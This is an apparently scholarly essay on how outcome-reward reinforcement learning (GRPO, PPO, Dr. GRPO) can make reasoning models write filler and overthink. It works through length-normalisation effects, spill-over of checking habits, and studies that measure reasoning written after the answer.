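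With a maximum response length, some apparent filler lowers the chance of success. If a second check sends 5% of responses past the limit before they state an answer, the chance of success falls from 1 to 0.95, and training makes the check less likely. The check then no longer counts as filler, because it affects success even if it contains nothing useful. The limits in these studies were low enough for this to matter, at 1,024 tokens for Li and colleagues and 380 or 768 for Singh and colleagues.

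### Habits that spill over

The second requirement, that behaviour at one prefix can change by itself, fails in every language model because the same parameters produce the next token at every prefix. Williams's proof for episodes includes this case. A parameter that a network uses at many steps receives the sum of the pushes from all of them. The pushes from places where a check is useless add up to zero on average, but those from places where it helps do not.

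Suppose a model faces two situations equally often. In the middle of a long multiplication, a check raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. After solving x² = 9, success is certain with or without a check. The logit of checking is the sum of a number shared by both situations and a number specific to each. All three numbers start at zero, so the model starts with a 50% chance of checking in each situation.

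At the multiplication, the prefix value is 0.7, the average of 0.6 and 0.8. The average push is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.05 times the step size, applied to both the shared number and the multiplication's own number. After the root, the average push is zero. As training continues, the shared number and the multiplication's own number rise together, while the root's own number doesn't change.

| | Shared number | Own number | Chance of checking |
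|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, at the start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After the root, at the start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Multiplication, later | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| After the root, later | 1 | 0 | 73% |

The probability of the useless check has risen from 50% to 73%, even though its own rollouts don't push it up or down on average. The model could treat the situations differently, since each has its own number, but an outcome reward doesn't, on average, lower the root's number as long as the extra check does no harm. If checking sometimes led the model to abandon a correct root, those rollouts would lower it. In a real model, the direction of the spill-over depends on whether similar text helps more than it hurts across all the places it appears.

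How much of a real model's checking works like this has to be measured. Mishra and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the updates from different rollouts overlap. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4B, on school mathematics problems and compared the gradients of rollouts within a group. Even with eight rollouts, the gradients amounted to only about two independent directions. The overlap may reflect shared phrasing, as they suggest, and the rollouts compared were all for the same problem, so the result does not show that checking spreads from one kind of problem to another.

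Spill-over would make filler more common on average. A useless check, for example, would spread because it resembles a useful one, not because it accompanied correct answers.

### Introns and filler

The comparison with evolved programs starts from a real likeness: selection and GRPO both reward useful and useless parts together.

A rollout, however, slightly changes the probability of each choice the model made, rather than leaving a copy of itself in the model. Updates from other choices sampled at the same prefix oppose that change. Junk in an evolving population faces no such opposition until a shorter competitor appears. A language model produces that competitor itself as long as it sometimes stops after finding the root, and its successful short answers push down the probability of the second check. This is the situation in Stevenson's second simulation, where longer programs did not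 gain on the short one.

The opposition weakens when the short answer becomes rare. If the model stops only 3% of the time, 78% of groups of eight that reach this point will contain no rollout that stops. Those groups push only towards checking. Their pushes are tiny, and the average is still zero, but only because a few groups push strongly the other way, and a short run may include hardly any of them. This resembles a population that has lost its last lean program, except that the model never completely loses the option of stopping.

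Drift also has something like the asymmetry in Altenberg's conjecture, that programs can always get longer but cannot shrink below a minimum. Suppose the model faces the same choice again after every check. With a 70% probability of checking, it writes 2.3 extra checks on average. The drift calculated earlier is about equally likely to move that probability to 85% or 48%, which give averages of 5.8 and 0.9 extra checks. The mean of those two averages is 3.4, higher than the original 2.3. The average amount of checking across many runs could therefore rise even if the amount in a typical run did not change.

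Hitchhiking works in much the same way in both cases. If a sound start usually leads to a check, checks become more common as the sound start does, just as junk spreads with the fit program that contains it. The effect ends once the sound start has taken over. Spill-over has no close counterpart in Tackett's or Luke's programs, where a useless branch gained nothing from resembling a useful branch elsewhere. One can distinguish the two effects by tracking, over training, how often a model checks after fixed prefixes where the answer is already settled. Hitchhiking leaves this rate unchanged, while spill-over raises it, and should raise it most when checking helps on many of the other training problems.

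## Length terms in the GRPO and PPO losses

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained only on outcome rewards, wrote much longer solutions than its base model. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, its correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for the base model, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that response length changes in markedly different ways under different training algorithms. The problems alone therefore cannot account for such growth, although people often read it as a sign that the model has learned to reflect and check its work.

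Part of the growth may come from the loss formula. Length normalisation divides each rollout's loss by its number of tokens, so the updates to useless steps no longer average out to zero.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum:

∇ log π(response) = ∇ log π(token 1) + … + ∇ log π(token T)

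The policy gradient multiplies this sum by the advantage. The derivation doesn't divide by T, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* concludes that the division doesn't belong in the loss. It suggests that PPO implementations may have inherited the division from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed size and the divisor is constant. In reinforcement learning the divisor varies between rollouts, so short correct responses get a stronger reward per token than long ones, and long wrong responses get a weaker penalty per token than short ones.

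For example, suppose a model has solved x² = 9 and is certain to answer correctly. It can stop at 100 tokens or check its answer again, which is filler and brings the response to 200 tokens. It does each half the time, and the advantage is +1 in both cases.

| What the model does | Probability | Push on the logit of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Checks again | 0.5 | +0.5 × 1/200 = +0.0025 |
| Stops | 0.5 | −0.5 × 1/100 = −0.005 |

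The average push is 0.25 × (1/200 − 1/100) = −0.00125, so training makes the useless check rarer. If the model has instead settled on −3 and will be wrong whatever it does next, the advantage is −1, so the average push flips to +0.00125. Length normalisation therefore discourages filler in correct answers and encourages it in wrong ones. This is the opposite of the effect people worry about, in which filler spreads by accompanying correct answers.

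The effect depends on a step's length relative to the rest of the response. A 100-token check at the end of a 10,000-token response changes the divisor by only 1%, so the two pushes nearly cancel. Starting the solution over would double the length and make the imbalance as large as in the table.

The same effect can discourage useful text. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that has to report the many objects in a crowded image. Early in training, shorter rollouts were more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by length strengthened the update on each of their tokens. This encouraged the model to report fewer objects.

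### When one habit serves right and wrong answers

A model often cannot detect whether it is heading toward a correct or an incorrect answer. If the same logit controls checking in both cases, the gradients from the two cases combine on that logit.

The advantages in any GRPO group sum to zero, so if right and wrong responses have the same lengths, the pushes of −0.00125 and +0.00125 cancel, whatever the share of correct rollouts. If wrong responses are twice as long (200 tokens without the check and 400 with a proportionally longer one), the push toward checking shrinks to 0.25 × (1/200 − 1/400) = 0.000625, and the net effect is to discourage checking.

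Wrong responses are usually longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that on MATH problems, correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small relative of R1, averaged 3,518 tokens and incorrect ones 11,519. So length normalisation does not automatically make a model wordier overall. It lengthens wrong answers to the extent that the model behaves differently when it is failing. That is plausible, since hard problems look different from easy ones and a solution that is going wrong tends to show signs of it.

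### The Dr. GRPO experiment

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It replaces division by each rollout's length with division by a constant, such as the maximum length, and does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

The paper compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from the MATH training set and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses lengthened under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter incorrect responses while maintaining accuracy. The paper describes GRPO's excess length as concentrated in incorrect outputs, which is consistent with the arithmetic. A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B after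 extra pretraining on mathematics. GRPO raised both accuracy and length, and Dr. GRPO limited the increase in length.

This is good evidence that some of the growth served no purpose, but weaker evidence about which term caused it, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once. In a group of eight with one correct response, dividing by the standard deviation triples that response's advantage, from 0.875 to about 2.65. With four correct responses, the division only doubles each one's advantage, from 0.5 to 1. Dropping the division therefore shifts weight away from problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which could also affect length.

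Dr. GRPO also has a cost. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as trading less bias for noisier gradients.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls Dr. GRPO unbiased, in the sense that its average update points along the gradient of the expected reward. The update is still not neutral towards length, because longer responses have more influence on it. A 200-token response contributes 200 token gradients to the sum and a 100-token response contributes 100, all with the same weight.

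Any rule that gives long responses less weight to even out their influence will push the model towards or away from filler in some cases. In the example of the second check, if a rollout of length T has weight w(T), the average push on the useless check is 0.25 × [w(200) − w(100)], which is zero only if the two weights are equal. Such a choice can arise between any two lengths, so avoiding this push entirely requires the same weight for every length.

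Ding and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between a correct gradient and length neutrality for different classes of models. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, notes that their analysis rests on explicit assumptions about what a model can realise, and that a biased update may still improve the model. The conflict does not contradict the claim that Dr. GRPO's gradient is unbiased, but "unbiased" does not mean that length has no influence on the update.

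Schwab also worked out when the bias does real damage. In his example, a model has three possible responses, and training subtracts the average reward, 0.9, as a baseline.

| Response | Probability | Length | Average push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.1 | 100 | −0.00189 |
| Right, short | 0.1 | 1 | +0.00901 |
| Right, long | 0.8 | 100 | −0.00712 |

The short correct response gains so much weight from its length that it pushes down both of the others. The long correct response loses more than the wrong one, so the chance of failure goes up. At these probabilities, this happens only if the long responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. It also requires variation in length among the right answers or among the wrong ones, so wrong answers being longer on average than right ones is not enough to cause it.

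In another of Schwab's models, reward fell at first when training used length normalisation, then recovered and overtook the reward from training without it. Schwab also names FlashREINFORCE, a 2026 method that still normalises by length, averaging over each rollout's tokens.

### A theorem about PPO

For PPO, Fatemi and colleagues proved a result that also involves λ, the weight on later changes in the critic's prediction. They consider a response of T tokens with a single undiscounted reward r at the end, and assume that:

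- r is not zero;
- the critic's prediction changes by at most a small amount ε from one token to the next;
- R, the gap between the reward and the critic's last prediction, has the same sign as r.

Now add up the advantages of all the tokens. The gap R counts fully for the last token, λ times for the one before, λ² times for the one before that, and so on. For a long response the total is close to R/(1 − λ), or 20R at the common setting of 0.95, however long the response is. PPO programs then divide by T, which gives

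average loss ∝ −R / (T(1 − λ)) + an error of at most about ε/(1 − λ)

With R = −1 and λ = 0.95, the main term is 0.02 for a 1,000-token response and 0.01 for a 2,000-token response. With R = +1, the values are −0.02 and −0.01. Because training minimises the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. At λ = 1, R counts fully for every token, so the total grows in proportion to T and the main term no longer depends on length.

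Inferring the model's behaviour from the loss needs more support than this. PPO changes the probabilities of tokens in responses the model has already written, rather than picking the finished response with the lowest loss. The effect on behaviour therefore depends on how the update changes token probabilities at the point where the model could have stopped.

Suppose the critic predicts 0 everywhere, the reward will be +1, and the model is equally likely to end its response or write 100 more tokens of checking. The token that ends the response has an advantage of 1, while the token that begins the check has an advantage of 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006. The average push on checking is 0.25 × (0.006 − 1), or about −0.25. With a reward of −1, it is about +0.25. This supports the theorem's conclusion through a different mechanism. The effect arises before any division by length, so switching to a constant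 divisor would not remove it, but an accurate critic would.

The limit on the critic is also strict. The main term is guaranteed to exceed the error only if ε is smaller than R/T. For a response of 10,000 tokens and an R of 1, each token must change the critic's prediction by less than 0.0001. A critic whose prediction changed noticeably at the decisive step in a solution would break this limit. The errors may partly cancel in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

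Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1, because at λ = 1 the possible error grows with the length of the response. But in DeepSeek-AI's comparison on MATH problems, PPO did much better at λ = 1 than at 0.95. A λ below 1, which encourages brevity in correct answers, may therefore reduce accuracy.

They also dispute the explanation of length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, arguing that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. That is true of the response's total loss, but the choice between stopping and checking happens at one token, and the division shrinks that token's contribution to the gradient.

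The paper's theorem about GRPO is that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ended the response, which the paper calls sufficient to encourage longer responses. This is true within one failed rollout, but without a length term, the failed rollouts that continued instead of ending cancel the effect on average.

### Training on problems with no correct answers

To test the PPO result, Fatemi and colleagues trained the same small R1 model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell during training, and the researchers took this correlation as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives response length.

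The correlation proves less than that, because a loss that is roughly proportional to 1/T falls whenever responses grow, whatever made them grow. The growth itself is more telling. No response was ever correct, so no filler could have spread by accompanying a correct answer. (A single run could also have drifted upward by chance.)

Training with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems had the opposite effect, and the model was soon writing fewer than 80 tokens per response. All rollouts in a group had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the only term left in the loss was the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the short responses to that penalty.

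Responses got shorter on problems that the model could sometimes solve. The researchers used three sets of four AIME problems, with average solve rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16% before training. Accuracy rose on every set while length fell, with both PPO and GRPO. The researchers then trained two R1 models with PPO on just eight MATH problems and tested the models more widely.

| Test | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
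|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU science questions | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Average accuracy held steady or improved, as Fatemi and colleagues report, but only because of the science questions. Both models lost between one and about three points on all three mathematics tests. The researchers also chose the versions of the models that gave short responses at reasonable accuracy. Even so, such a small loss after cutting more than a third of the tokens suggests that much of the original text was unnecessary.

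The loss formula may not explain all of the reduction in length. A response without a boxed answer received a reward of −1, lower than the reward for a wrong answer, so the reward penalised any response that reached the length limit before answering. This penalty favours shorter responses under any update rule.

### How much of R1-Zero's growth this explains

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports nearly equal growth in the length of R1-Zero's right and wrong answers. If length normalisation had been the main cause of that growth, the wrong answers should have grown more.

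| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 621 characters | 4,965 characters | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect responses | 1,039 characters | 8,206 characters | 7.9 times |

Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training, so the table shows no sign of the faster growth in wrong answers that the length term should cause. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero solved many problems that the base model had failed, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Right answers could also have grown because the model carried over habits from wrong ones.

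R1-Zero's training may not have used the term. *DeepSeekMath* includes the division by length in its GRPO objective, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not. Its objective uses the probability of the whole response, so the gradient is a sum over tokens that is not divided by length. The published formula may simplify what DeepSeek's code computed, but if it is exact, length normalisation explains none of the growth.

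When DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had therefore been keeping responses shorter, and at least some of the extra length helped the model reach correct answers.

PPO can also restrain length through its penalty for drifting from the reference model. It usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token, so a longer response can accumulate a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may keep responses from growing. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss separately, so responses may grow more in a GRPO run simply because the reward doesn't include this per-token penalty.

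None of this shows that the added text was useful. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected on its work in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. However, a model may reflect more when its attempt is already going wrong, in which case reflection could help and still show no benefit in this comparison.

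## How much reasoning comes after the answer: measurements of overthinking

Text that a model writes after it has the answer is the most visible candidate for filler. Researchers usually measure it in finished models by finding the point in a response where the model has the answer and counting the tokens that follow. This measure of overthinking is narrower than length alone, the initial definition in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025). A long response to a hard problem may need every step, but text after the answer at least looks dispensable.

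Several of these studies find that about half of a typical response comes after the answer. It is harder to show whether that text is filler, and harder still to show whether training on correct answers caused it.

### Counting from the first correct solution

Chen, Xu and colleagues made an early measurement of overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024, published at ICML 2025). They studied two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. QwQ wrote 901 tokens when asked for the sum of 2 and 3.

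They used another language model to split each response into solutions, which are stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. QwQ's response contained 13 solutions. The first gave the answer, 5, within 39 tokens. Later ones broke the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, subtracted to check the result, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

Their measure, outcome efficiency, is

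outcome efficiency = average over problems of σ × (tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens)

where σ is 1 if at least one solution in the response is correct and 0 if none is. For 2 + 3, this gives 1 × 39/901, or 4.3%.

That example is extreme. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, QwQ averaged 52.3% and R1 averaged 51.0%. On elementary-school word problems, QwQ averaged 41.9% and R1 averaged 45.9%. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest.

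The formula penalizes wrong answers as well as wasted tokens, because a response without a correct solution scores zero whatever its length. QwQ got 93.0% of MATH500 right, so among its successful responses, the average share of tokens up to the first correct answer was about 52.3/93.0, or 56%. The other 44% came after it. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that wrote one solution per problem, had an efficiency of 75.4% because it got 75.4% of the problems right. The formula also counts everything before the first correct answer as useful, including any restatement of the problem.

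### Settling on an answer, right or wrong

The figures are similar for newer models. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (May 2026) tested five models on five sets of mathematics and science problems. They cut off each response after every step and prompted the model for a trial answer. They then found the earliest step where the trial answer matched the model's final answer, right or wrong. Between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens came after that step, depending on the model.

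This method detects an answer that the model could give but has not yet written down. It can also misclassify useful work. Suppose the trial answers for x² = 9 are 3, then −3, then 3 again. The first trial answer already matches the final one, so the method counts the later check that corrected −3 to 3 as text after the answer.

The match can also be seen only after the response is finished. Min and colleagues tested two rules that a developer could apply while the model is still writing. One stops the model when its confidence in its trial answer passes 95%, and the other stops it when three trial answers in a row agree. When the confidence rule first applied, the trial answer was wrong in 44% of cases, and 42% of those responses reached the right answer when allowed to continue. For the agreement rule, the figures were 64% and 55%.

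The paper's stopping method waits until the model starts repeating itself, then tests whether its trial answer is confident and stable. It cut tokens by 26.2% on average without lowering average accuracy. This is a more cautious estimate of how much text these models can do without, about half to two thirds of the estimate from the hindsight count.

### Verbose and harmful overthinking

Continuing to reason after a correct answer can also lead a model to abandon it and end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues call this harmful overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026). They distinguish it from verbose overthinking, in which the model continues past a correct answer but still ends with a correct one.

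Responses were split at line breaks, and an answer was forced before the first line and after every line. The harmful rate is the share of all questions on which some forced answer was correct but the final one was wrong.

| Model and test | Final accuracy | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct point | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
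| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons a correct solution, because the researchers used the true answer to find the first correct point, so a lucky guess along the way counts as a correct answer. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. A model that made five independent random guesses per response would hit the right option at least once in 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of cases. Its last guess would be right 25% of the time, so its harmful rate would be 76% − 25%, or 51%.

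Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation. If random changes of answer were the cause, multiple-choice questions should show at least as much harm as open-ended questions. In their tests of models that reason about images, harmful overthinking affected 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved open-ended ones. The open-ended questions may have been harder, but the gap suggests that guessing doesn't fully explain the harm.

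When the researchers stopped the image models as soon as an answer had stayed the same for two steps, the average response length fell from 17.2 lines to 5.1, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. Some responses switch from the correct answer to a wrong one and later return to it, so stopping early can leave them with the wrong answer.

Steps that lead a model away from a correct answer lower its chance of success, so they are not filler, and training, on average, makes them less likely. Only verbose overthinking could become more common by appearing alongside correct answers.

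The amount of verbose overthinking varies widely between models. DualMind-VLM, a model trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, wrote about 5 unnecessary lines per response, while R1-VL wrote 15 or 18 (the paper gives both figures). Training may explain much of that difference, but R1-VL also started from a weaker base model.

### Checks that come before the answer

On some tasks, models write little after the answer. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (February 2026) gave models descriptions of networks with up to 160 nodes. One task was to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every node. They reported that QwQ-32B, a later version of the model Chen and colleagues tested, had an outcome efficiency above 88% on every graph task.

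Their average covers only responses that contain the correct answer, so mistakes do not lower it. The comparable figure for the older QwQ on MATH500 is the 56% calculated above. The task seems to matter more than the version, since the newer QwQ also scored lower on mathematics than on graphs. In many graph problems, the answer is a single number that the model reaches only at the end of a long calculation, so it may have little to add afterward.

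Self-checking nevertheless took up a substantial part of the responses. Zhang and colleagues measured it by splitting the responses at words such as "wait", "but" and "so" and having another language model classify each segment. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the checks found an error. The researchers concluded that frequent but ineffective checking is the main source of overthinking on these problems.

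A count that starts at the answer misses filler that can come earlier, such as steps that nothing later depends on. But a check that finds no mistake is not necessarily filler. Suppose one check in four catches a mistake that would have made the answer wrong. The other three look ineffective, but a model that skipped all its checks would lose one correct answer for every four checks it skipped.

### Truncation probing

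In the largest of these studies, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026), Guan, Li and colleagues collected 16 responses from each of six models to each of 963 questions. They cut every response at intervals of roughly 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. The share of correct answers shows how well the model does if it has to answer at that point.

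The reference point is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. From it they calculate two quantities:

overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens up to the best cut / all tokens)

accuracy loss = accuracy at the best cut − accuracy at the end

If a 4,000-token response first reaches its peak accuracy of 90% after 1,000 tokens and ends at 80%, its overthinking ratio is 75% and its accuracy loss is 10 percentage points.

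| Test | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 |

The models wrote the most surplus text on MATH500 and lost the least accuracy there, which supports distinguishing verbose from harmful overthinking. Later in the responses, most steps left the measured accuracy unchanged, but the ratio of decreases to increases rose.

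The calculated accuracy loss is probably too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% at all 21 cuts of a response. All 16 sampled answers will be right at a given cut with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so at least one of the 21 cuts will show a perfect score about 99% of the time. The calculated loss will then average about 10 points, even though the true accuracy never fell. This effect disappears when a model is certain to be right or wrong, so it should be smallest on tests like MATH500, whose problems such models nearly always solve. The table shows that pattern, but real instability on harder questions would produce it too.

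Truncation probing also forces the model to answer immediately, whereas the prefix value is the chance of success if the model continues in its own way. Halfway through a long multiplication, a model may be unable to answer immediately but almost certain to reach the right answer if it continues. Once the model has reached a correct answer, a forced answer may be right, but the model might switch to a wrong one if it continued. A step that makes this switch less likely raises the prefix value without changing the forced answer. Flat accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a step is filler, and Guan and colleagues caution that the changes they measured do not show what any single step contributed.

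### Redundant in one response, useful on average

All these studies judge reasoning after the model has finished responding. In an invented example, a model answers 100 problems, gets 90 right at first, and then checks every answer. The check leaves the 90 right answers unchanged and corrects six of the ten wrong ones.

A study that looks for the first correct answer in each response will find 90 checks after it, none of which changed the result. In the six repaired responses, the correct answer appears only after the check has found the mistake, so those checks count as work done before the answer. This method therefore classifies the same behaviour differently depending on its outcome. Yet if the model stopped checking, its score would fall from 96 to 90.

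The 90 checks are still filler if the model was certain to keep its right answers. But the model can drop them and keep the six useful ones only if it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Until it can, the same habit produces both kinds of check, and training that reinforces the useful checks could also make the others more common, producing plenty of text after the answer without any reward for filler.

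A check after a correct answer may also be useful. If it raises the model's chance of keeping the answer from 90% to 95%, it is not filler. It would still look redundant in most responses, because the model would have kept the answer anyway.

Retraining a model to write less is a better test than counting tokens, because researchers can then measure the effect of writing less over many problems. Chen and colleagues did this with QwQ by trimming its correct responses and training it to prefer the trimmed versions to its longest responses.

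| Version of QwQ | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Trained on responses cut after the first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| Trained on responses that kept one more correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 |

Keeping one re-check recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The two trained versions differ by only nine problems out of 500, so chance could account for much of the difference. The stronger result is that the version with one re-check used 45% fewer tokens than the original and solved just one problem fewer. On average, most of what QwQ wrote after its answer on these problems was unnecessary. On AIME 2024, the same training nearly halved the length of its responses, and it again solved one problem fewer, though that test has only 30 problems.

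In Guan and colleagues' data, the apparent waste depends heavily on hindsight. They calculated the fewest tokens needed to match the accuracy of full reasoning if whoever chose when to stop knew all the results, which a working model does not. Choosing a separate stopping point for each response required 14.2% of the usual tokens. Setting one limit per question, shared by all 16 responses, required 35.0%, and choosing only whether to reason about a question at all required 71.4%.

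### Where the habit could have come from

Even an exact count of the filler in a finished model's responses would not establish where the filler came from. The model could have learned to check its answers from its pretraining text, from imitating another model's responses, or from reinforcement learning.

There is some evidence for each. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that base models already contain internal representations of backtracking before any reasoning training. Later training seems mainly to reshape these representations and put them to use.

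Models can learn to overthink by imitation, without any reward. Three of Min and colleagues' five models, and three of Guan and colleagues' six, are smaller models that DeepSeek-AI trained to imitate R1's responses. DeepSeek-AI did not train them with reinforcement learning, so no outcome reward reinforced their filler directly. Their overthinking ratios in Guan and colleagues' study were still between 65% and 69%, compared with 41% to 74% for the other three models. However, R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning, which could have produced the overthinking that the smaller models copied.

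Developers may also have good reason to include such text in training examples, because checks that look useless in the finished model could have helped to train it. According to Hu and colleagues, one study found that reflection rarely changes a finished model's answer, but that training on examples with reflection makes the model's first answer more accurate.

Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would separate these sources better. R1-Zero's responses grew longer under outcome rewards alone, but a character count doesn't show whether the added text came before or after the answer. Min and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1, which they trained further on 12,000 mathematics problems.

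| Further training | Average accuracy | Change in average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | – |
| Standard GRPO | 65.8% | +3.4% |
| Standard imitation training | 61.4% | +32.5% |

In this experiment, imitation lengthened responses far more than reinforcement learning did, which is evidence against the idea that GRPO always makes a model much wordier. We can learn little from it about how wordiness arises, because the model had already learned to reason at length from R1. The figures also cover whole responses, so the text after the answer could have grown while the rest shrank.

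Hu and colleagues describe studies in which responses first became shorter during reinforcement learning and then longer, so measurements at only two points could show either a rise or a fall. Tracking the text after the answer throughout a single training run would be more informative. In one such run, with a Qwen3 model, the amount of checking after the answer increased.

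## A Qwen3 training run in which checking grew after the answer

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO can reinforce needless checks along with the reasoning that found the answer, because every token of a successful rollout gets the same positive advantage. This is the idea of hitchhiking, though they don't use the word. As evidence, they first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, using DeepSeek-AI's recipe for R1-Zero. The reward depended only on a correct answer and the required format, not on length.

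### Locating the answer

To separate checks before the answer from checks after it, Wei and colleagues split the thinking in each response into sentences. After every sentence, a parser searched the text so far for a candidate answer, and a verifier compared the candidate with the reference answer. They call the first sentence at which the two matched the point of answer emergence. In rollout A for x² = 9, the answer emerges at the line that gives the positive root as 3, and the multiplication of 3 by 3 comes afterward.

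They counted words associated with checking before and after that point. They treated those after it as signs of possible overthinking, but didn't assume that all later text was redundant.

Many failed rollouts never contain the correct answer, so the researchers needed another measure to compare them with successful ones. They counted answer revisits, the number of times a rollout repeats its own final answer, right or wrong, after first stating it. They compared only rollouts for the same prompt, so differences in problem difficulty could not affect the result.

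Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose during training, and checking words became more common both before and after the answer. Successful rollouts also repeated their answers more often than failed rollouts for the same prompt.

One AIME problem asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. Early in training, the model worked out the time as 3 hours and 24 minutes but answered 344. Midway through, it converted the time correctly and answered 204, which is right. Late in training, it reached 204, then rechecked the speeds and times and gave the same answer.

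### The proposed feedback loop

Wei and colleagues report that successful rollouts contained slightly more overthinking than failed ones at the start of training. In their account, GRPO reinforces everything in successful rollouts, including the extra checking. The model then checks more, so the next batch of successful rollouts contains even more checking, and the small difference grows.

They support this with a simplified formula in which the same advantage multiplies the gradients of sentences before and after the answer. They claim that continuing past the answer gains positive credit when it is correlated with a positive advantage, not that training reinforces every token after the answer. They also note that the formula leaves out clipping.

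That condition is too weak. Suppose ten rollouts answer the same prompt. Four never find the right answer. The other six find it and keep it, and of those, four check again and two stop. Every check after a correct answer is then in a successful rollout, so checking correlates with success. But the model chooses between checking and stopping only after it has the answer, when both choices always succeed, so the pushes still cancel on average.

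Wei and colleagues compared successful rollouts with failed ones, which doesn't show whether continuing after reaching the right answer made a correct final answer more likely. Testing that would require comparing rollouts that continued with rollouts that stopped at that point.

Exceptions to this balance, such as clipping, could still favour checking. Length normalisation, which their loss includes, would work against it.

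### Why successful rollouts repeat their answers

Successful rollouts may revisit their answers more often simply because a sound check confirms a right answer, while a check of a wrong answer may replace it. For example, one rollout asked for the positive solution of x² = 9 might answer 3, check, and answer 3 again. Another might answer −3, check, and change its answer to 4.5. Both check once, but only the first revisits its answer.

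When a rollout finds its answer could also matter, because one that finds it halfway through has more room to repeat it than one that settles on an answer in its last line. If failed rollouts tend to search longer before settling on an answer, they will have fewer revisits even with just as much checking.

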